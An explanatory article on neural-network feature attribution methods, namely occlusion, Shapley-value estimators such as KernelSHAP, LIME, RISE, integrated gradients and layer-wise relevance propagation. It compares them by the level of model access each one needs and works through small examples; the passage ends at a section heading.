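# Occlusion, integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation: what each attribution method needs from a model

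## Attribution scores and the three levels of access to a model

Feature attribution methods give each input feature a score for its share in a single prediction of a model. They belong to explainable AI, the field that tries to make the outputs of machine-learning models understandable to people. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a small neural network that predicts the strength of concrete from its ingredients and age. For one batch that the network predicted to be weak, cement and age received negative scores because the batch contained little cement and was younger than average. The batch also contained a large amount of blast furnace slag, which received a positive score that partly offset the negative ones.

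Three families of methods produce such scores for neural networks. Occlusion replaces a feature and records how much the output changes. Integrated gradients adds up derivatives of the output along a path between two inputs. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output score backwards through the network, layer by layer, to the inputs. Which method a person can use depends on how much access they have to the model.

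### The model as a function

Attribution methods treat a trained model as a function f that takes d numbers, the features x = (x₁, …, x_d), and returns one number, the score f(x). The features may be pixel values, laboratory measurements or the amounts of each ingredient in concrete. In regression, the score is the predicted quantity, such as a price. In classification, the score measures the evidence for a class, and comparing it with a threshold or with the scores of other classes gives the decision.

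A classifier with many classes usually computes one raw score per class, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each logit and divides it by the sum of the exponentials. Attribution methods usually explain the logit, since the probability of a class also changes whenever the logit of a rival class changes. The choice of which output to explain can change the sign of an attribution score. Samek and colleagues analysed a photograph of a passenger car and a locomotive. Both vehicles contributed positively to the logit for "passenger car", but the locomotive contributed negatively to the log-odds of "passenger car" against all other classes, because a locomotive is evidence for a different class.

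A neural network computes f in a sequence of layers, each made up of neurons. A neuron multiplies each number from the layer below by a weight, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and applies a nonlinear function to the sum. The most common one is the ReLU, which turns negative sums into zero. The result is the neuron's activation. The weights are fixed after training, but the activations depend on the input.

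The gradient of f at an input is the list of its d partial derivatives. Each derivative is the rate at which the score changes as one feature increases and the others stay fixed. The gradient is not yet an attribution, because it doesn't measure how much each feature contributed to the score. For example, if a model adds 2 points for every year of age, the derivative with respect to age is 2 for everyone, but age contributes more to an eighty-year-old's score than to a child's.

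### Baseline and completeness

A feature's contribution to a prediction only makes sense in comparison with something. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) therefore defines an attribution relative to a baseline x′, an input that represents the absence of the features. The attribution is a list of numbers (a₁, …, a_d), where aᵢ is the contribution of xᵢ to the prediction at the input x. The paper's reason for using a baseline is that people who blame an outcome on a cause implicitly compare it with what would have happened without the cause. In regression, one can often put the comparison in everyday terms. *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models* (Letzgus, Wagner and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of asking why an item is valued at 1,200 dollars when its usual price is 1,000.

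Common baselines include a vector of zeros, the average of the data, a random training example and, for images, a black or blurred picture. None is neutral in every setting. For example, a black pixel can be part of what an image shows. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, show how much the baseline affects the scores, using the function f(x) = x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1), where the output is 1. From the baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients gives each feature ½. From the baseline (1, 0), it gives the first feature 0 and the second 1, because the first already has its final value. Both results are correct because each accounts for the change in output from a different baseline.

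Completeness is the property that the scores add up to the change in output between the baseline and the input:

a₁ + a₂ + … + a_d = f(x) − f(x′)

Completeness has several other names. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm* (Ancona, Öztireli and Gross, 2019) lists efficiency, summation to delta and conservation, which is the usual term in work on LRP. When attributions are complete, the scores have the same unit as the prediction, so the attribution of a price is a list of amounts of money. Sundararajan and colleagues consider this especially useful when people use the model's numerical output and not just the top-ranked class, as with a model that estimates insurance premiums.

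Completeness is a weak test of quality, though. Letzgus and colleagues point out that one can rescale almost any set of scores to get the right total. Completeness is separate from faithfulness, which is whether an attribution reflects what the model computes.

### Query, gradient and structural access

What a person can obtain from a neural network falls into three levels, each of which includes the one before.

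Query access means being able only to send inputs to a model and read its outputs. Customers of a paid image-recognition interface have this kind of access. Samek and colleagues name Google's Cloud Vision and Clarifai as services whose predictions one can study by occlusion without having the source code. Occlusion also works on models that have no useful derivatives, such as decision trees. Recent research also studies models under this restriction. *UNBOX* (2026) deals with vision models that outsiders can reach only through an interface, and *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) describes a search for planted flaws in clinical models, mainly from their predictions. In practice, occlusion needs the interface to return a score, because if it returns only the winning label, replacing a feature has no visible effect until the label changes.

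Gradient access means being able to get the derivative of the output with respect to each input. Anyone who has loaded a differentiable model into a library such as PyTorch or TensorFlow has this access, even without knowing what the layers are. These libraries use automatic differentiation, which records the operations that produce the output and then applies the chain rule backwards through them to compute all d derivatives in one pass.

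With query access alone, one can approximate the gradient by changing each feature slightly and measuring the change in the output, but this takes d + 1 queries for d features. A 224 × 224 image has 50,176 pixels, so a single gradient would take more than 50,000 queries even without counting colour channels separately. An interface that rounds its outputs could also erase the small differences being measured.

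A provider can release gradients while keeping the weights secret, so gradient access is a separate level. Providers have reason to hesitate, because gradients can help an attacker copy the model. *SoK* (2026), a survey of privacy attacks that exploit explanations, notes that a single gradient query reveals all the weights of a linear model. It also describes an attack that used gradients to copy an image classifier. The copy reached 81% accuracy after 2.5 million queries, while a comparable attack with only predictions used 20 million.

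Structural access means being able to read the network's layers, weights and activations. Anyone who downloads a network with open weights, such as the image classifier VGG-16, has it. LRP needs this level because it divides the score at every layer according to the weights and activations there. Samek and colleagues add that the model must consist of a standard sequence of layers, such as linear or convolutional layers alternating with ReLUs and pooling layers, or be convertible into one. LRP also assumes that the network's internal representation is reasonably disentangled, with separate neurons or directions carrying separate effects, which no level of access guarantees. In *XpertAI*, Letzgus, Müller and Montavon (2024) extend this requirement to any method that relies on the model's computational graph.

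This ordering is based on what each method needs from a model. Samek and Müller (2019), in *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, already distinguished explanation methods that work on any model from those that need gradients and those that exploit internal structure. The more familiar terms black-box, grey-box and white-box access are less useful here because authors define grey-box access differently. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) uses the term for limited views of the internals, such as hidden activations or log-probabilities. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses it for access to logs, prompts and records of tool calls, with no view of the internals. Neither definition specifies whether someone with grey-box access could run integrated gradients.

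### Where all the methods agree

The methods give identical answers on a linear model without a bias, f(x) = w·x = w₁x₁ + … + w_dx_d, when the baseline is zero.

- Occlusion of a single feature sets xᵢ to zero. The output falls from w·x to w·x − wᵢxᵢ, and the difference is wᵢxᵢ.
- Integrated gradients multiplies the distance xᵢ − 0 by the average derivative on the straight line from the baseline to the input. The derivative of a linear model is wᵢ everywhere, so the product is wᵢxᵢ.
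- The basic form of LRP, known as LRP-0, gives each input the fraction wᵢxᵢ / (w₁x₁ + … + w_dx_d) of the output score. The denominator equals the output, so wᵢxᵢ remains (as long as the output is not zero).
- The Shapley value, which comes from cooperative game theory, is a feature's contribution averaged over all orders in which features can be added. Adding feature i raises the output by wᵢxᵢ no matter which features are already in place, so the average is wᵢxᵢ too.

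For f(x) = x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃ at the input (1, 1, 1), every method returns the scores 1, 2 and 3, which add up to the output, 6. Samek and colleagues prove this agreement for all four methods, and Ancona and colleagues prove it for occlusion, integrated gradients and two related methods.

The result depends on the baseline and the LRP rule. If the baseline x′ is not zero, occlusion, integrated gradients and the Shapley value still give the same score, wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ). LRP-0 takes no baseline input, so its scores stay at wᵢxᵢ unless one first shifts the features to put the baseline at zero. Some other LRP rules favour positive weights over negative ones, so their scores differ from wᵢxᵢ even on a linear model if it has weights of both signs.

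Under those conditions, the families can differ only where the quantity being explained is a nonlinear function of the features. In logistic regression, the logit is linear but the probability is not. Suppose two features each contribute 2 to a logit of 4. All the methods then give each feature a score of 2 for the logit. The probability is 0.98, compared with 0.50 at the baseline. Occluding one feature lowers it only to 0.88, so occlusion gives each feature about 0.10. These two scores add up to about 0.20, less than half of the 0.48 rise from the baseline. Integrated gradients and the Shapley value divide the whole rise and give each feature 0.24.

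Occlusion, integrated gradients and the Shapley value can agree even when the model is nonlinear. They agree if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature and each equal to zero at the baseline. When these three methods disagree, the cause is interactions between features, where the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. LRP can give different scores from the other three even without interactions, because its result depends on how the network computes the function.

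### What the model computes and what the data are like

People use attributions to learn what a model computes, or to learn about the data and the world behind them. Samek and Müller describe an image classifier that recognised horses partly by a copyright tag, because many of the horse photographs in its training set carried one. An attribution that highlights the tag is right about the model, and anyone debugging the classifier needs to see it, but it would badly mislead a reader who took it as information about horses. An attribution that is right about the model can also mislead in this way when the data have no flaw. This can happen when a model makes good use of a suppressor variable, a feature unrelated to the target that helps prediction by cancelling noise in another feature.

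The two questions can call for different calculations, even on a linear model. A method that removes a feature has to replace its value. Marginal replacement draws the new value from the feature's overall distribution, while conditional replacement draws it from the distribution given the remaining features. The two are equivalent when the features are independent. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) examines what happens when they are not, using the model x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃ at (1, 1, 1) with normally distributed features of mean zero. Shapley values with marginal replacement are 1, 2 and 3, as before. With conditional replacement, correlated features share credit. If x₂ and x₃ have unit variance and a correlation of 0.8, the scores for the same model become 1, 2.4 and 2.6. The agreement on linear models therefore holds for a fixed baseline or for marginal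 replacement, but not for conditional replacement.

Conditional replacement can give a nonzero score to a feature the model does not use. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model on health-survey data from 25,535 people to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Body mass index was not an input, and its score was zero under marginal replacement. Its score was nonzero under conditional replacement because it correlates with the features the model does use.

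They argue that the right choice depends on the purpose, and they tested this on two tasks. In the first, they used a model of loan defaults, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and set the top ones, up to ten, to their average values. The ranking from marginal replacement lowered the predicted risk much more than the ranking from conditional replacement, as expected, because changing a feature the model doesn't use has no effect on its prediction. The second task used real gene-expression data from leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The ranking from conditional replacement recovered more of the true genes, because the fitted model used only a few genes from each correlated group, and sharing credit within the groups recovered some that the model had left out. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) also recommends marginal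 replacement for explaining the model and conditional replacement for exploring relationships in the data.

The gene result is encouraging but limited, because the simulated response was a simple sum of gene activities plus noise. Sarpong and Commey warn that most attribution methods compute associations relative to a chosen reference distribution. They add that these associations become causal effects only under assumptions about how the data arose, and that authors rarely state those assumptions. A high score for a gene is a reason to test that gene in the laboratory, but it does not establish that changing the gene would change the response.

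The level of access to a model affects what someone can learn about its computation much more than what they can learn about which inputs are common. Someone who has all of a network's weights but none of its data can work out its output for any input. They can't tell which combinations of inputs are common, so they can't carry out conditional replacement. A hospital with only query access to a vendor's model but thousands of patient records can at least estimate how the features vary together among its patients.

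## Occlusion and other methods that only query the model

In occlusion, the score of part i is the drop in the output after one replaces that part:

Rᵢ = f(x) − f(x with part i replaced)

A positive score means the output was higher with the part in place, and a negative score means it was lower. A part can be a single feature but is often a group, such as a patch of an image or a sentence in a document. Computing the scores takes one query for the original input and one for each part.

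### The sliding grey square

Zeiler and Fergus introduced the procedure for images in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013). They wanted to know whether a network that classifies photographs responds to the object or to its surroundings. They moved a grey square across a photograph and mapped the probability of the correct class for each position of the square. Subtracting these values from the probability for the uncovered photograph gives the occlusion scores.

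One photograph showed a Pomeranian and a ball. When the square hid the dog's face, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply, and the most probable label became "tennis ball" if the ball was still visible. Zeiler and Fergus also recorded activations inside the network, which requires structural access. In a picture of a car, the most strongly activated group of neurons in one layer responded to text on the car, but the class probability depended most on the wheel. Strong activation therefore doesn't reliably show that the output depends on a feature.

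The number of queries depends on the patch size and the stride, which is the distance the patch moves each time. Samek and colleagues used 32-pixel patches with a stride of 16 on images 224 pixels wide. This gives (224 − 32)/16 + 1 = 13 positions in each direction, or 13 × 13 = 169 occluded copies of each image. Away from the edges, each pixel is covered by four patches, and averaging their scores gives one value per pixel. A stride of 8 would require 625 copies, and a stride of one pixel would require 37,249.

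### Patch size and replacement value

A shorter stride makes the map smoother, but each score still describes a whole patch. Samek and colleagues found that occlusion maps indicate relevant regions rather than individual pixels. Smaller patches locate evidence more precisely, but they may hide too little to affect the output. For example, the output of a network that recognises a dog by its fur will hardly change if a patch hides only a few hairs. A large patch can hide the whole dog, but the map doesn't show which part of the dog mattered.

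The replacement value matters just as much. A grey square hides little of a grey road, so the road can get a score near zero even if the classifier relies on it. A square also adds edges that weren't in the photograph. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) describe a related problem in *RISE*. If one pastes an oval part of an image onto a plain background, the classifier may label the result a balloon.

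Blurring avoids sharp edges but leaves rough shapes and colours in place. Petsiuk and colleagues note that a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings, so a low score may only mean that the blur removed little information. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes filling the patch with random pixel values instead. Samek and colleagues mention inpainting, in which a generative model fills the patch with plausible content, as a way to avoid visual artefacts. The score then also depends on the generative model, because the classifier's output hardly changes if that model paints a removed dog back in.

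Preprocessing can also determine the replacement colour without the user noticing. Many networks subtract an average from each pixel before the first layer. *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison* (2021) points out that setting pixels to zero after this subtraction amounts to choosing a particular constant baseline image. If the network subtracts the average colour, zero then represents that colour, whereas zero in the original file is black. Someone who queries the model through an interface can usually change only the original file.

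### Why single removals do not add up

Occlusion scores are generally not complete when features interact. In the earlier example, f(x) = x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1), setting either feature to zero lowers the output from 1 to 0, so each gets a score of 1. The scores add up to 2, twice the change in output from setting both features to zero.

The total can also be too small. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) gives an example in which three men answer 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly and together earn one dollar for each correct answer by the best of them, or 5 dollars. Without the first man they would earn 4 dollars, so occlusion gives him a score of 1. Removing either of the others changes nothing, so the occlusion scores account for only one of the five dollars.

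The sign of an occlusion score can also mislead. In another of their examples, a sickness score is 0 for a patient with neither a fever nor a cough, 5 for a patient with just one of these symptoms, and 2 for a patient with both. For a patient with both, removing either symptom raises the score from 2 to 5, so occlusion gives each symptom −3, even though having both symptoms raises the score from 0 to 2.

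In all three cases, occlusion tests each feature only with everything else in place. *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (Fel, Cadène and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of face recognition, where hiding one eye or the mouth may have little effect, but hiding both may have a large one. Finding such effects requires removing several parts at once.

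### The Shapley value and its cost

The Shapley value tests a feature against every possible combination of the others. Let v(S) be the output when the features in the set S keep their values and the remaining features take replacement values. For d features, the Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over all sets S that do not contain i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The second bracket is the change in output when feature i joins the set. The first is the probability that exactly the features in S come before i in a random order.

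In the story of the three men, the first man adds 5 dollars if he comes before the second and 1 dollar if he comes after. Both happen equally often, so his Shapley value is 3. The second man adds 4 or 0, which averages to 2, and the third always adds 0. The values sum to 5 dollars. For the sickness score, each symptom adds 5 when it comes first and −3 when it comes second, so each gets 1. Completeness always holds, because in every order the changes sum to the difference between the actual output and the baseline output.

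Lundberg and Lee asked 30 people to assign credit in the sickness example and 52 people in the story about the men. The answers matched Shapley values much more closely than they matched the values from the other methods tested. This supports the idea that people find Shapley values a natural way to share credit, but the study did not test faithfulness on a complicated model.

Lundberg and Lee also proved that, among methods that add up one score per feature, only the Shapley value has all three of these properties: the scores add up to match the output, missing features get zero, and a feature's score doesn't fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much in every combination. The proof takes v as given, so it doesn't specify how to replace absent features, for example by marginal or conditional replacement.

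The main obstacle is cost. There are 2ᵈ sets of features, and the exact calculation needs the output for each. Ten features take 1,024 queries and twenty take about a million. An image divided into a 7 × 7 grid has 49 patches and would take about 563 trillion, or almost 18,000 years at a thousand queries per second. (This counts one query per set. Averaging over many replacement values multiplies the cost.)

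### Estimating the effects from a sample of subsets

The simplest shortcut is to draw random orders and average the change when a feature joins. Each draw takes two queries, one with the feature and one without it, and the standard version repeats the process separately for every feature. KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, uses each query for all features at once. It samples sets of features, queries the model on each and fits a linear model that predicts the output from which features are present. The coefficients are the scores. The regression gives a set S the weight

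π(S) = (d − 1) / [ C(d, |S|) · |S| · (d − |S|) ]

where C(d, |S|) is the number of sets of that size. With four features, sets of one or three features have a weight of 0.25 and sets of two have 0.125. Very small and very large sets count most, because they show a feature's effect almost alone or with almost everything else in place. The formula gives the empty set and the full set infinite weight, which forces the linear model to match both outputs exactly and makes the scores complete.

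In the sickness score example, the fitted scores must sum to 2 and come as close as possible to 5 for each symptom alone. The best compromise is 1 each, which is the Shapley value. The regression is exact if it includes all 2ᵈ sets and approximate if it uses a sample. In tests on two decision trees, one with 10 input features and one with 100, KernelSHAP needed fewer queries than direct sampling for the same accuracy. Explaining an image classifier still takes many queries. Lundberg and Lee used 50,000 samples to explain a classifier of handwritten digits.

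KernelSHAP builds on LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). LIME divides the input into parts that people can recognise, such as words or patches of similar pixels. For each query, it keeps a random number of randomly chosen parts and runs the model on the result. It then fits a linear model to the outputs, giving more weight to samples closer to the original input. The linear model uses only a small number of parts, K, so that people can read it. The user chooses the number of queries, and Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 to explain a random forest of 1,000 decision trees.

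LIME's weights depend on a distance measure and a width that the user chooses. Lundberg and Lee show that the resulting scores generally differ from Shapley values and need not be complete. The linear fit may also be poor if the model is strongly nonlinear near the input, but the user can check this by measuring how well the fit predicts the sampled outputs. How the input is divided into parts also limits what the scores can explain. For example, if a classifier labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro", no single patch explains the label.

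The method can still uncover serious flaws. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a classifier that separated online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data. The explanation of one prediction highlighted words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

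RISE, the method of Petsiuk and colleagues, uses random masks on images and doesn't fit a model. It tosses a coin for each cell of a 7 × 7 grid, enlarges the grid to the size of the image with soft edges, and shifts it by a random amount. Multiplying the image by the mask darkens the cells that came up zero. After N masks M₁, …, M_N, the score of a pixel is

score(pixel) = [ 1 / (N · E[M]) ] · Σ f(image × Mₖ) · Mₖ(pixel)

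where E[M] is the average mask value. As *Explaining by Removing* (2020) explains, this is the average output when the pixel is present, if one ignores the soft edges. A pixel with no effect therefore gets the average output over all masks, not zero. The scores can rank regions, but they don't add up to the prediction. Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 queries for the network VGG-16 and 8,000 for ResNet-50, and some of their maps still contained visible noise.

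Fel and colleagues instead measure how much each patch contributes to the variation in the output under random masking. Their method estimates the total Sobol index, a quantity from the study of physical simulations:

Tᵢ = E[ variance of f when only patch i varies ] / (total variance of f)

Suppose f is the product of two mask values, each uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Each value alone accounts for 3/7 of the variance, and their interaction accounts for the remaining 1/7. Each value's total index includes the interaction, so it equals 4/7. Total indices can therefore sum to more than 1, and the difference between a patch's total index and its own share measures how much the patch interacts with others.

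To estimate the indices, the method draws two sets of N masks, A and B. For each patch, it makes a copy of A in which only that patch takes its values from B, and compares the outputs. With d patches, this takes N(d + 2) queries, or 3,936 for an 11 × 11 grid with N = 32. The indices are never negative, so they don't show whether a patch supported the class or counted against it. A signed version takes the sign from ordinary occlusion, which requires more queries.

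Novello, Fel and Vigouroux (2022), in *Making Sense of Dependence*, reduce the number of queries by using the same ones for every patch. They draw p random on-off masks and query the model once for each. They then use the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which can detect nonlinear relationships, to measure how strongly the output depends on whether each patch was visible. On a 7 × 7 grid, they used 764 or 1,536 queries in total.

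The same outputs can also reveal interactions between pairs of patches. The interaction score is the HSIC score for the pair minus the two patches' separate scores. In a photograph of a puma, the interaction between the left and right whiskers scored 9.2, while the most important single patch scored 8.2. Novello and colleagues picked such images because they show clear interactions, which not every image does.

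### When removing many parts helps

Petsiuk and colleagues compared RISE with sliding-square occlusion using the deletion test, which removes pixels from the highest attribution to the lowest and measures the average class probability along the way, so a lower score is better. On ResNet-50, RISE scored 0.108 and occlusion 0.142. Fel and colleagues found a much larger gap on a related network, with 0.127 for RISE, 0.121 for the Sobol method and 0.350 for occlusion. Occlusion did worse there than removing pixels in random order, which scored 0.235. The two results for occlusion differ so much that its settings probably matter a great deal.

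Fel and colleagues found the opposite for text. They explained how two language models classified film reviews as positive or negative, then deleted up to 20 words from each review in order of importance. Removing words one at a time gave the best ranking for both models. On BERT it scored 0.531, compared with 0.598 for the better Sobol version (lower is better). The Sobol masks removed about half of the words on average, which often destroyed the sentiment. When Fel and colleagues changed the masks to remove far fewer words, the score improved to 0.527. Removing many parts at once helps to find interactions, but it also makes the input less like the one being explained.

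### What query access makes possible

Like occlusion, the methods that remove many parts work on random forests, third-party services and programs that combine several models with hand-written rules. They need only a number to explain, which the user can construct. Petsiuk and colleagues applied RISE to an image-captioning system, using the probability of one word in the caption, such as "horse" or "carriage". Novello and colleagues explained an object detector by combining the position of a box, its class and the detector's confidence into one score. When the detector labelled a zebra as a cat, their map highlighted an actual cat in the corner of the picture.

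Methods that only query the model also provide a check on methods that use its internals. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) uses RISE with 4,000 masks as such a control. If a method designed for a particular type of network is no more faithful than RISE, access to the network's internals has not improved faithfulness.

### Services that return only a label

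When a service returns only the winning label, removing one part of the input at a time reveals little. Removing random parts many times still works to some extent, because the yes-or-no answers can be combined into a frequency. In LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues allow the model's output f to be a binary indicator. With RISE, a pixel's score would become the fraction of the masks showing it that leave the label unchanged.

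This loses a lot of precision. Of 4,000 masks, about 2,000 show any given pixel, and a share based on 2,000 yes-or-no answers has a standard error of up to 0.011. Regions whose scores differ by only a percentage point or so therefore cannot be ranked reliably. If the label stays the same under every mask, or changes under every mask, all regions get the same score.

### Removing text from a language model's prompt

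A language model reads a prompt as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability for each possible next token. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of a whole response. This allows a direct form of occlusion, which the literature calls leave-one-out attribution:

score of passage i = log P(response | full prompt) − log P(response | prompt without passage i)

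*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) gives this formula for passages, and *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) defines the same quantity for single tokens. The response stays fixed and only the prompt changes, so the interface must return the probability of a response that the user supplies. A chat window is not sufficient because it shows only text.

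Leave-one-out needs about one query per part, so a prompt of 10,000 tokens takes about 10,000 queries. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for estimating all the scores in which the number of model calls depends on the permitted error, not the prompt's length. The paper also proves that no algorithm with the same kind of access can do better by more than a constant factor. The result assumes that the model is stable, which roughly means that the effects of removing many tokens together shrink quickly as the number of interacting tokens grows. The method needs more than query access, because each call uses derivatives and tokens are faded out gradually inside the attention mechanism. Liaw and colleagues tested it on Llama-3.2-1B, a small model with open weights.

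Removing random combinations of passages takes less compute than removing tokens one at a time. *Training a Utility-based Retriever Through Shared Context Attribution for Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2025) uses this approach and, like LIME, fits a regression to the logits of the response. Its method ranked passages more than 20% better than other attribution methods on test questions that each came with ten passages, some useful and some irrelevant.

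Results are weaker when the goal is to find the actual source of a claim in an answer. *Cited but Unused* (2026) tested leave-one-out on six models and reported AUROC scores from 0.541 to 0.667, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. ContextCite, which fits a regression to 64 random removals, scored only 0.507 on one of these models. The likely reason is that a model can often produce the same claim from another passage or from memory, so the response stays probable whichever passage is removed. Leave-one-out can correctly measure the effect of removing a passage and still fail to identify the source the model used.

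### When the interface returns only text

Many users see only the model's text output, and the same prompt can produce a different output each time. A different answer after removing a sentence is therefore weak evidence that the sentence mattered. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025) samples many answers to the original prompt and many to a prompt with one token replaced. It measures how similar the answers are in meaning, then tests whether the replacement changed them more than chance variation would. This takes many queries. With 20 answers per version, a 200-token prompt needs 4,020 queries even if each token has only one replacement.

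The Shapley value needs a number for every set of parts, so each text answer must first be converted to a number. *llmSHAP* (2025) suggests scoring the sentiment of each answer, or its similarity to the answer to the full prompt. The choice affects what the scores measure, because a sentence in the prompt may affect the tone of an answer without affecting its content. *llmSHAP* also warns that some of the Shapley value's guarantees can fail when answers are random. For example, two sentences with identical roles should get equal scores, but they may not if the model answers the same prompt differently each time. Storing and reusing the first answer for each set makes the calculation consistent, but the scores still depend on which answer came up first.

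Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, avoid most of the queries by training two separate networks. They collect prompts and responses from the language model and train the first network to distinguish matching pairs from mismatched ones. This network guides the training of the second, which picks out the prompt sentences that best account for a chosen part of the response. Once trained, the second network explains new responses without querying the language model again.

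Because of this saving, nobody observes what the language model does when a sentence is missing, unless they also query it with shortened prompts during training, which Rezaee and colleagues treat as optional. They describe their method as observational and not causal. A sentence that merely discusses the same subject as the answer could score highly even if deleting it would change nothing. Training on mismatched pairs should reduce this problem, but only removing the sentence can show whether the language model depended on it.

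## Integrated gradients, which needs derivatives

With access to derivatives, one can measure how the output responds to every feature at once, without removing any of them. However, the gradient only describes the immediate surroundings of an input, so it can miss a feature that the prediction depends on. Sundararajan and colleagues show this with a network that has one input and one ReLU:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

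The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays there. At x = 2 the function is saturated, meaning that it has levelled off, so the derivative is 0, and multiplying it by the input still gives 0. Yet changing x from 2 to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

Integrated gradients avoids this problem by averaging the derivative between the baseline and the input. Between 0 and 2, the derivative is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so its average is ½. Multiplying this average by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which is the full change in output.

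### The formula and its relation to occlusion

With several features, all of them move together in a straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x. The score of feature i is

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + t(x − x′)) dt

where t is the fraction of the way covered. Economists know the same formula as the Aumann-Shapley method, which divides the cost of a shared project among its users.

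*Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) writes occlusion in a similar form, as the distance feature i moves multiplied by the average derivative along the way, with the other features held at their final values. For f(x) = x₁x₂, the derivative with respect to x₁ is x₂. At the input (1, 1), occlusion keeps x₂ at 1 and gives x₁ a score of 1, while integrated gradients raises x₂ from 0 to 1 and gives x₁ a score of ½.

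Integrated gradients can also differ from the Shapley value. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(x₁, x₂) at the input (1, 3) with a baseline of zero. Along the straight line from baseline to input, x₁ is the smaller of the two, so integrated gradients attributes the whole output of 1 to it. The Shapley value gives each feature ½, because the output rises only when both features have their input values. The researchers consider it somewhat subjective to prefer one answer over the other.

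### Why the scores add up

Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. Let g(t) = f(x′ + t(x − x′)) be the output at each point on the line. By the chain rule, its derivative is

g′(t) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + t(x − x′))

Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 gives g(1) − g(0) = f(x) − f(x′) on the left and the sum of all the scores on the right.

The proof requires f to be continuous and to have derivatives at almost every point on the line. A ReLU has no derivative at its kink, but the line usually crosses kinks only at isolated points, which don't affect the integral. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives the exception of max(x₁, x₂), where the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) lies entirely on the kink, so the scores are undefined.

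Software returns an answer even then, because it assigns some value to the derivative at a kink. One can write max(x₁, x₂) as ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + x₂. Libraries usually set the derivative of ReLU at zero to 0, which gives x₂ all the credit. Writing the same function as ReLU(x₂ − x₁) + x₁ gives it all to x₁ instead.

Inputs close to this one have well-defined but unstable scores. All the credit goes to x₁ at (1.01, 1) and to x₂ at (1, 1.01). *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) shows that in networks with ReLU or max functions, there may be no limit on how fast the scores change with the input. It also proves that there is a limit when the gradient itself changes at a limited rate.

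### How many gradients it takes

In practice, one replaces the integral with a sum over m points on the line:

IGᵢ(x) ≈ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · (1/m) · Σₖ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)), for k = 1, …, m

Each point takes one forward and one backward pass, which give the derivatives for all features. The number of passes therefore depends on the number of steps, not the number of features. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum of the scores within 5% of the correct total. They used 100 to 1,000 for a translation system because it was highly nonlinear.

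For the saturated function above, 50 steps give 0.96 and 300 steps give 0.993; the exact value is 1. A single step evaluates the gradient only at the input, so with a zero baseline the result is gradient times input, which is 0 here.

Completeness provides a simple check on the calculation. If the scores don't add up to f(x) − f(x′), the calculation needs more steps. *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation* (Cui and Fan, 2026) proposes the size of this mismatch as the measure of an explanation's quality, in place of tests that delete features or compare heatmaps with human judgement. But every path from the same baseline to the same input gives the same total, so a small mismatch shows that the integration is accurate but not whether the total is divided well among the features.

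### One function, one set of scores

Integrated gradients has implementation invariance because a derivative depends only on the values of the function. The derivative ∂f/∂xᵢ is the limit of [f(x with xᵢ increased by h) − f(x)] / h as h approaches zero. Two networks with the same output for every input have the same quotient for every h, and therefore the same derivatives wherever these exist.

For example, one network might output x directly and another compute ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which also equals x. The second has two extra neurons, but its derivative is still 1 on both sides of zero. Backpropagation multiplies and adds the derivatives of the individual layers, and by the chain rule the result is the derivative of the whole function. LRP scores, however, can differ between two networks that compute the same function.

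### Networks without biases

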